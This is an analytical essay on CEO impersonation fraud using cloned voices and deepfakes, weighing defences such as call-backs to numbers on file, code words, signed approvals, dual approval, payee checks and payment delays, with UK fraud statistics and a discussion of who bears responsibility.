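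If the requester offers to ring back, that call won't confirm the request, because the employee still won't have identified the caller, who can spoof the number on the screen. This is true even if the employee has left a voicemail for the real executive and the phone rings ten minutes later. The caller is probably the executive, but may be the fraudster trying again to hurry the payment. The employee can take the call, explain the rule, hang up and dial the number on file.

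### Have deepfakes made the advice obsolete?

*AI has “fully defeated” most of the ways people authenticate*, published by the security software company ThreatDown, argues that deepfakes will turn the familiar advice to confirm requests through a second channel into a liability. The article describes that advice as responding to a suspicious request by calling the chief financial officer or, preferably, starting a video call, and concludes that it "is obsolete".

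The article supports this with two cases, one of which is the Arup fraud. In the other, an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation received an invitation to a Zoom meeting with what seemed to be several senior colleagues. The employee's microphone didn't work, and the impostors recommended a Zoom extension that was malicious software.

The advice is to call a colleague yourself, but in both cases the victim joined a meeting the attackers had arranged. The cases therefore don't show whether an impostor could still deceive a victim who called back on a number on file.

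ThreatDown still has a point about badly worded advice. An employee told only to "use a second channel" might count the video call they were invited to. Voice cloning also weakens the call-back somewhat, because a fraudster who has hijacked the executive's number no longer needs to imitate the executive's voice unaided when the employee rings.

Voice cloning lets through far fewer additional fraudsters when the employee calls back than when the employee relies on the incoming call. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts and have hijacked the executive's number in ten of them. If 5% of mimics and 80% of clones pass, as in the earlier example about recognising a voice, cloning raises the number who get through on incoming calls from 500 to 8,000. With call-backs, the number rises from less than one to eight. The figure of ten is invented, but call-backs keep their advantage as long as hijacking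 an executive's number is much harder than telephoning an employee.

### Code words

ThreatDown advises people to agree on secrets in person and exchange them on calls. One such secret is a code word, a phrase that only certain people know and use to check whether an unexpected request is genuine. Heaton recommends that a company's directors and finance team have one and never write it in an email. The FBI and Friends Against Scams recommend code words for families.

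A correct code word proves only that the speaker knows it, and that could be the chief executive, anyone else who was told it, or a fraudster who found it out. Unlike a call-back, a code word works on a call the employee receives, so it is useful when a real executive calls from a hotel or a borrowed phone. It also takes only a few seconds.

A company's code word is harder to keep secret than a family's because more people know it and some of them leave. Someone may save it in a shared document or say it in a meeting that software transcribes. A fraudster may also get it from a helpful employee by saying "Before we go on, I need to check it's really you," and then use it on the next employee. The person making the request should therefore always say the code word first, and the company should change it after any use on a doubtful call and whenever someone who knows it leaves.

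People also forget code words, especially if years pass without an unexpected request. A chief executive who has forgotten the word will make excuses, as an impostor would, so an employee who accepts excuses can't tell them apart. If the caller doesn't know the word, the employee should call back without arguing. Even if the caller does know it, the employee shouldn't release a large payment on the code word alone, because it may have leaked. Code words are best used to end most impostors' calls quickly.

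A question about a shared memory can also verify a caller's identity, and it needs no preparation. In 2024 a Ferrari executive stopped an impersonation attempt by asking about a book the real person had recommended, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. Goregaokar suggests that the person checking start a video call and ask about something mundane that nobody has put online. Nobody has to remember a phrase, and the question can change each time. But an accounts employee who has met the chief executive twice may have no such memory, and a fraudster who has read the executive's email may know the answer.

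ThreatDown also suggests reading out one-time passcodes. Each code expires after a single use, which avoids the problem of a leaked phrase staying in use for months. However, the FBI tells people never to give anyone a two-factor code by email, text or encrypted message, because impostors ask for such codes to take over accounts. A company that trains staff to read passcodes aloud would have to make very clear which codes they may share.

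### Signed approvals

A digital signature replaces the shared secret with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The executive keeps the private key on a phone or a small hardware device, and colleagues hold the public key. When the executive approves a payment, the device uses the private key and the exact text of the approval, including the amount and the account number, to produce a signature. A colleague's software checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed a single digit of the account number. The executive never has to reveal the private key, and nobody can produce a valid signature without it as long as the signature scheme is sound.

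After the Arup fraud, Byrne argued in *AI Breaks the World, Crypto Fixes It, Part IV* for verifying callers by cryptographic signature, calling a private key, at least for now, "the only thing in the world an AI can't fake". He imagines an employee on a Zoom call with four colleagues, whose signatures the employee's software checks against public keys it already holds. If all four signatures are valid, the employee knows that either the colleagues are real or somebody has obtained all four private keys. Byrne thinks good key management can make obtaining them extraordinarily difficult, though not impossible.

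Byrne is right that this avoids any judgement about faces and voices, because a signature proves that someone controlled a key. But whoever steals an unlocked phone may control its key too, and a false lawyer can deceive a real executive into signing a payment. The public keys, like phone numbers, have to come from the company's own records, because a key that arrives with the request shows only that the sender has a key.

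The electronic signature service in the alleged scheme didn't provide this kind of proof. A notice from such a service shows that someone used it to send a document, and the sender can usually type any name. Employees who hear that "signed" requests are safe could easily mistake such a notice for that proof, so the company has to tell them which system to accept.

An article for techUK (2024), a British technology trade body, describes identity-based encryption, which lets an organisation verify that only approved participants can join a group call. It cites MIKEY-SAKKE, a protocol from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Such a system would keep an outsider with a perfect deepfake out of the company's own meetings, but it couldn't stop the outsider from inviting an employee to an ordinary Zoom call. The company would also need a rule that nobody acts on payment instructions given in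 a meeting outside the system.

Most companies would find it easier to have executives log in to the payment system with a passkey and approve payments there. A passkey is a private key that stays on the user's device and works only with the genuine website, so the user can't read it to a caller or type it into a fake page. An instruction by phone would then have no effect until the executive approved it in the system. A call-back is still useful for an unusual payment, because if someone has stolen the executive's key, the executive can say they never approved the payment.

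## Payment rules that do not depend on one employee

The alleged scheme deceived an employee at each of two banks, but only one of the banks lost money. In October 2024, prosecutors say, an employee of the New York investment bank authorized a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same method. Brinsa draws this comparison from the indictment and writes that in New York the fraud fooled its target but "didn't get past the people behind that person".

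The New York bank did not necessarily have better controls, because nobody outside the case can say which control worked, or whether one did. Brinsa found only half a sentence about the back office in the indictment, and no reason for its decision. A second approver may have refused to sign, or a clerk may have spotted a mistyped account number or known that the chief executive was on holiday. The Rhode Island bank may also have had a second approver, whom the group deceived too. *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs*, an ABC News story republished by the Newport radio station WADK, gives the Rhode Island bank's exact loss but nothing about how it handled the payment.

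If Brinsa's account is accurate, an employee's approval was not enough to send money from the bank in the New York attempt, and somebody could still intervene between approval and release. Brinsa asks readers who in their own company could stop a payment at that point.

### What each rule is for

In his November article, Heaton lists six rules for companies. Four concern secrecy and verifying who is calling. The other two require that two people approve a first payment to a new account and that any large, urgent, first-time payment be delayed. Brinsa adds a check on who owns the receiving account. Both writers also want companies to protect employees who delay a payment.

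Dual approval is meant to stop a fraudulent payment even when an employee who can make payments believes an impostor. Heaton wants two named people to approve any new payee or change to bank details, including one who did not take the original request. That person won't have heard the chief executive's voice, spoken to the lawyer or promised anyone secrecy.

Many companies require a second signature only above a certain amount, but a fraudster can ask for less than that. With a threshold of $3 million, two of the six losses that prosecutors itemise would have needed only one approver, even if each victim sent the money in a single transfer. A fraudster could also keep larger sums under the limit by splitting the payment, as happened at Arup. Heaton's rule is harder to avoid because the fraudster almost always needs the company to pay an account it has never paid before.

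He applies the same rule to changes in who can approve payments. Otherwise, someone posing as the chief executive could ask the accounts department to appoint a second approver the impostor had chosen, and the two approvers could then approve a fraudulent payment without breaking the rule.

Two honest approvers can still send money to the wrong account if both know that the company is buying a business but neither asks whether the account belongs to the seller. A payee check addresses this failure. Brinsa wants someone who was not on the call to confirm the account "with information the callers didn't supply".

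For an existing supplier, the checker can compare the account with the one the company paid last time. An acquisition is harder because there is no earlier payment. The checker could look in the signed purchase agreement, if the company's own legal department holds it, or ask the seller through contact details found independently. Sending a small test payment doesn't help, because if a fraudster owns the account, the payment will arrive and the fake lawyer will confirm it.

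A delay gives people time to carry out the other checks. Heaton says a large, urgent, first-time payment should wait until the call-back is done, which is better than waiting a fixed number of hours. The finance director in the Singapore case had a night between the deepfake video call and the transfer, and still sent the money. Time alone may still help a little, since the employee might run into the real chief executive. Stopping a payment before it leaves is also much easier than recovering it afterwards, especially if the recipients quickly convert it into cryptocurrency.

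Protecting employees who delay suspicious payments addresses a conflict between their interests and the company's. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 1% chance that an order to send $2.85 million is fraudulent. Holding the wire for a day saves the company an expected $28,500 and costs it about $390 in interest, at 5% a year. But there is a 99% chance that the order is genuine and the delay will annoy the chief executive. Without protection, a sensible employee may pay even though waiting would be better for the company.

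Heaton's rule is that nobody gets in trouble for the delay. Staff will probably judge that promise by what happened to the last person who relied on it. A chief executive can make it more believable by thanking an employee who has just held up one of the executive's own payments. Payment software that requires a second approval before releasing money gives stronger protection, because the employee doesn't have to defend a decision to wait.

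### The alleged scheme under these rules

The table applies each rule to the routine that prosecutors describe. The responses in the last column are possibilities, not allegations.

| Rule | Where it would interrupt the scheme | How an impostor might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvers for a new payee | The employee accepts the lawyer's instructions, but a colleague who took no part in the calls must also approve | Call the colleague too, or tell the employee to describe the payment as routine |
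| Two approvers for a change of approver | The false chief executive asks for a different second approver | Pose as the other person who must agree to the change |
| Payee check | The lawyer supplies an account that nobody can trace to the seller | Say that it belongs to an agent handling the deal, and send forged papers |
| Delay until the call-back | The employee has approved the wire but cannot release it | Invent a penalty for lateness, or ask for a sum too small to trigger the rule |
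| Protection for the employee | The employee has doubts but is afraid to offend the boss | Threaten dismissal, or claim to have suspended the rule for this deal |

These rules take effect when the group needs the company to release money, and at that point the quality of the cloned voice matters much less. None of them would stop the first email or the call from the supposed chief executive.

If a payment needs two approvers, the impostor's best response is probably to call the second one as well. A group that has already copied the chief executive's voice can use it again with little extra effort. If both approvers rely on what the same callers told them, the second signature adds little protection. The second approver therefore has to reach the chief executive through the company's own contact details, or at least see a record that somebody else did.

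Someone doing a hurried payee check who asks only whether the account has a plausible explanation could accept forged papers, like those the fraudsters allegedly sent in the older Israeli case. The checker has to ask the genuine seller or supplier whether the money should go to that account.

Some attackers don't need to persuade an employee. Heaton describes a November warning from two Indian government bodies about attackers who use AI to help them break into the payment systems of banks and financial technology firms, then send the money themselves. The two bodies advised verifying payees, watching for sudden changes to their details and releasing no money until every approval is complete. The payment system has to enforce such rules, because a written policy alone can't stop an attacker who has broken in. It also has to prevent any single account, including an administrator's, from changing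 the approvers.

### Approvers who sign without checking

Dual approval can fail without anyone noticing when the second approver trusts the first. As an invented example, suppose an impostor can deceive 10% of the employees who can approve payments. If the second approver is just as easy to deceive but judges independently, 1% of attempts succeed. If the second approver signs 80% of requests without reading them and judges the rest independently, 8.2% succeed, so the second approval removes less than a fifth of the risk.

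It is understandable that people sign without checking. Nearly every request is genuine, so an approver can go years without seeing a fraud and comes to expect that checking will find nothing. The second approver may also be unaware of the secrecy, the sudden deal and the unfamiliar lawyer that the first employee heard about, and see only a payee, an amount and a colleague's signature.

Companies can attach the original message and the record of the call-back to the payment, so the second approver sees what the first one saw. They can also make the second approver enter the account number from an independent source, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking a button. The second approver shouldn't report to the person who requested the payment, because a junior employee may find a finance director as hard to refuse as the first employee found the chief executive.

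Companies could also put a fake payment request in the queue from time to time and see who approves it. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. Approvers would see suspicious requests more often, and managers would learn whether second approvers read requests before approving them. Managers should use the results to improve procedures, not to punish people, or approvers will protect themselves by delaying every request.

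### Cost and urgent payments

Heaton calls the rules cheap and says most of them take "a page of writing", but following them also takes staff time. A company that adds 300 payees a year and spends ten extra minutes checking each one will need 50 hours a year. Applying the same checks to every payment would take far longer, which is a good reason to concentrate on new accounts and changed details.

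At 5% a year, holding a payment for one day costs only 1/7,300 of its value in interest. If at least one in every 7,300 payments of a given size is fraudulent, and the delay lets someone stop it, the money saved covers the interest lost on all of them. A missed deadline can cost much more, for example if a buyer loses a deposit or a supplier stops work.

Most payments that can't wait go to accounts the company already knows. Monthly payroll goes to staff accounts already on file, and a trading firm that suddenly has to post more collateral sends it to its usual clearing house. Heaton's delay applies only to large, urgent payments to new accounts, and legitimate payments seldom meet all three conditions. When one does, as at the end of an acquisition, the company usually knows weeks ahead and can check the account before the closing day.

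Some exceptions are legitimate, such as when a hospital needs emergency equipment from a supplier it has never used. The company should have a fast procedure for these cases, with deputies available at night and at weekends, but it should still require both approvals. Otherwise, fraudsters will claim an emergency to avoid the second approval.

If a very small company has only one person in accounts, the owner has to be the second approver. This works because the impostor in a CEO fraud usually pretends to be the owner, and a real owner who has to log in and approve the payment personally will see a transfer they never ordered. The arrangement fails if the owner has given the employee their password.

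### The scale of CEO fraud in Britain

The losses in the indictment are so large that they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary company faces this fraud. Figures from UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, are more useful. In the first half of 2026, criminals took £659.5 million through payment fraud of all kinds, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Authorised push payment fraud, the British term for tricking victims into sending the money themselves, accounted for £316 million of this, up 22% on a year earlier.

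CEO fraud accounted for only £3.3 million, about 1% of the authorised push payment total. Heaton, citing UK Finance's half-year report, adds that the figure had more than doubled and that CEO fraud had the highest average loss per case of any type of scam. Credit Connect's *£629.3m stolen by fraudsters in 2025* (2025) reports that investment scams averaged £15,098 in the first half of 2025, against £2,325 for authorised push payment fraud as a whole. If investment scams still averaged about that much, CEO fraud averaged more, which suggests that the £3.3 million came from fewer than 220 cases.

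The doubling is less alarming than it sounds, because UK Finance reports that losses from CEO fraud fell to a record low in 2025. The rise in the first half of 2026 was probably not much more than £2 million, which a single successful fraud of the kind alleged in New York could explain.

The statistics may also leave out some of the largest losses. The British financial technology company in the indictment allegedly lost $11.6 million, or more than £8 million at 2024 and 2025 exchange rates. That is over twice the total for CEO fraud in the first half of 2026, and about five times the highest possible total for the first half of 2025. If the company paid in either period, the UK Finance figures for CEO fraud don't include its full loss. It may have paid at another time or from an account outside Britain, or its bank may have put the loss in a different category.

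British businesses lose much more to invoice and mandate fraud than to CEO fraud. In invoice and mandate fraud, someone persuades a company to redirect a genuine payment, often by claiming that a supplier's bank details have changed. Heaton gives the losses for the first half of 2026 as £18.7 million, 75% of it from business accounts, or about £14 million. That is more than four times the total for CEO fraud. The gap was already wide in 2025, when invoice and mandate fraud cost business and other non-personal accounts £28 million, according to *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026).

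This strengthens the case for dual approval and payee checks, which work against both cloned executives and fake supplier emails. A company that thinks a cloned chief executive is too unlikely to justify the trouble still has to worry about fake supplier emails, which training employees to recognise cloned voices would not stop.

### What name matching by banks can do

Banks carry out a limited payee check of their own, called Confirmation of Payee in Britain. The payer enters the intended recipient's name, the receiving bank compares it with the name on the account, and the payer learns whether they match before sending the money. This works well against a fraudster who tells a company to pay a known supplier but gives the number of an account in somebody else's name.

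It is much weaker against a fraudster who gives the account holder's true name. Someone posing as a lawyer can say the money must go to an obscure company handling the acquisition, and the name will match because that company does own the account. The bank has then confirmed who owns the account, but the employee still doesn't know whether their employer owes that owner any money.

The published loss figures don't show how much fraud name matching has prevented. UK Finance links the 2025 record lows for CEO fraud and for invoice and mandate scams to the industry's investment in fraud prevention generally. British banks introduced name matching in 2020 alongside other measures, so a fall in losses five years later can't be attributed to it alone. CEO fraud losses then doubled while the check was still in place, though the numbers are too small to prove that it had stopped working. Better evidence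 would be how often payers cancelled after a mismatch warning, and how many of those cancelled payments were fraudulent.

Banks probably did not check the recipient's name against the account number for many of the transfers in the New York case. Most of the itemised victims are American, and the group allegedly used accounts in nine countries. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that governs wire transfers, generally lets a receiving bank rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. An American company may therefore get no protection from typing the right name into a wire instruction.

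### Who is responsible

If the allegations are true, the fraudsters are to blame, but commentators disagree about who should have prevented the fraud. Lewis ran a cartoon whose caption mocks "one cooperative employee". But he also writes that companies have conditioned employees to follow the boss's orders without second-guessing them, which would mean the employee was doing what the company had taught.

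In a comment under Schneier's post, Clive Robinson asks whether the fault lies with the "running scared or overworked" employee or with "their corporate bosses". He doesn't answer, though he describes the employee more sympathetically than the bosses.

An employee who knowingly skips a required check bears some responsibility, at least if they had the time and authority to carry it out. It is much harder to blame someone who followed the company's procedure and believed a convincing clone of a familiar voice. Barrington and colleagues found that most people would mistake the clone for the real speaker, so a company can't reasonably rely on an employee's ability to recognize a voice to protect its money.

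Managers have more control because they decide who can send a payment alone, whether the software enforces a second approval, and what happens to an employee who questions an order. Heaton places the fault in the payment process, which is the managers' responsibility. This is the most convincing answer for companies in general, but it doesn't show that managers at the alleged victims were careless, because those organizations' payment rules are not public. A hospital system or mutual fund company may well have required two approvals and lost the money because the group deceived both approvers.

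UK Finance, which represents banks, says the financial sector "cannot remain the sole line of defence" and wants stronger obligations on technology and telecommunications companies. It reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through payments the customer never approved. In CEO fraud, however, the customer's own employee orders the payment, and an article published by UK Finance says this kind of manipulation bypasses important controls at the bank. An opinion piece on UK Finance's website calls it "unsustainable" to ask banks to solve the problem at the point of payment.

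Banks have a financial interest in this argument, and they can help prevent the fraud themselves. The sending bank can see that a pet food company is about to wire millions to a country where the company has never done business. The bank can't easily tell a fraud from a secret acquisition, but it can call the company's finance director before releasing the money. The first of the two articles itself urges banks to look for signs of manipulation and detect these scams before the money leaves.

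A large company usually bears the loss. Article 4A generally leaves it with a customer whose own authorized employee ordered the wire. British victims of authorised push payment fraud got back 62% of their losses in the first half of 2025, according to Credit Connect, but Britain's October 2024 reimbursement rules exclude all but the smallest businesses and apply only to payments within the country. Managers of larger companies can set better payment rules, and their companies' exposure to these losses gives them a strong financial reason to do so.

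Brinsa and Heaton say little about the banks that held the conspirators' accounts. Those banks could see when each account opened, who opened it, and how quickly millions of dollars arrived and left. They would have more reason to act on such signs if they had to share the victims' losses. Britain already splits the cost of reimbursing victims equally between the sending and receiving banks, but a company as large as most of the alleged victims would not qualify for reimbursement.
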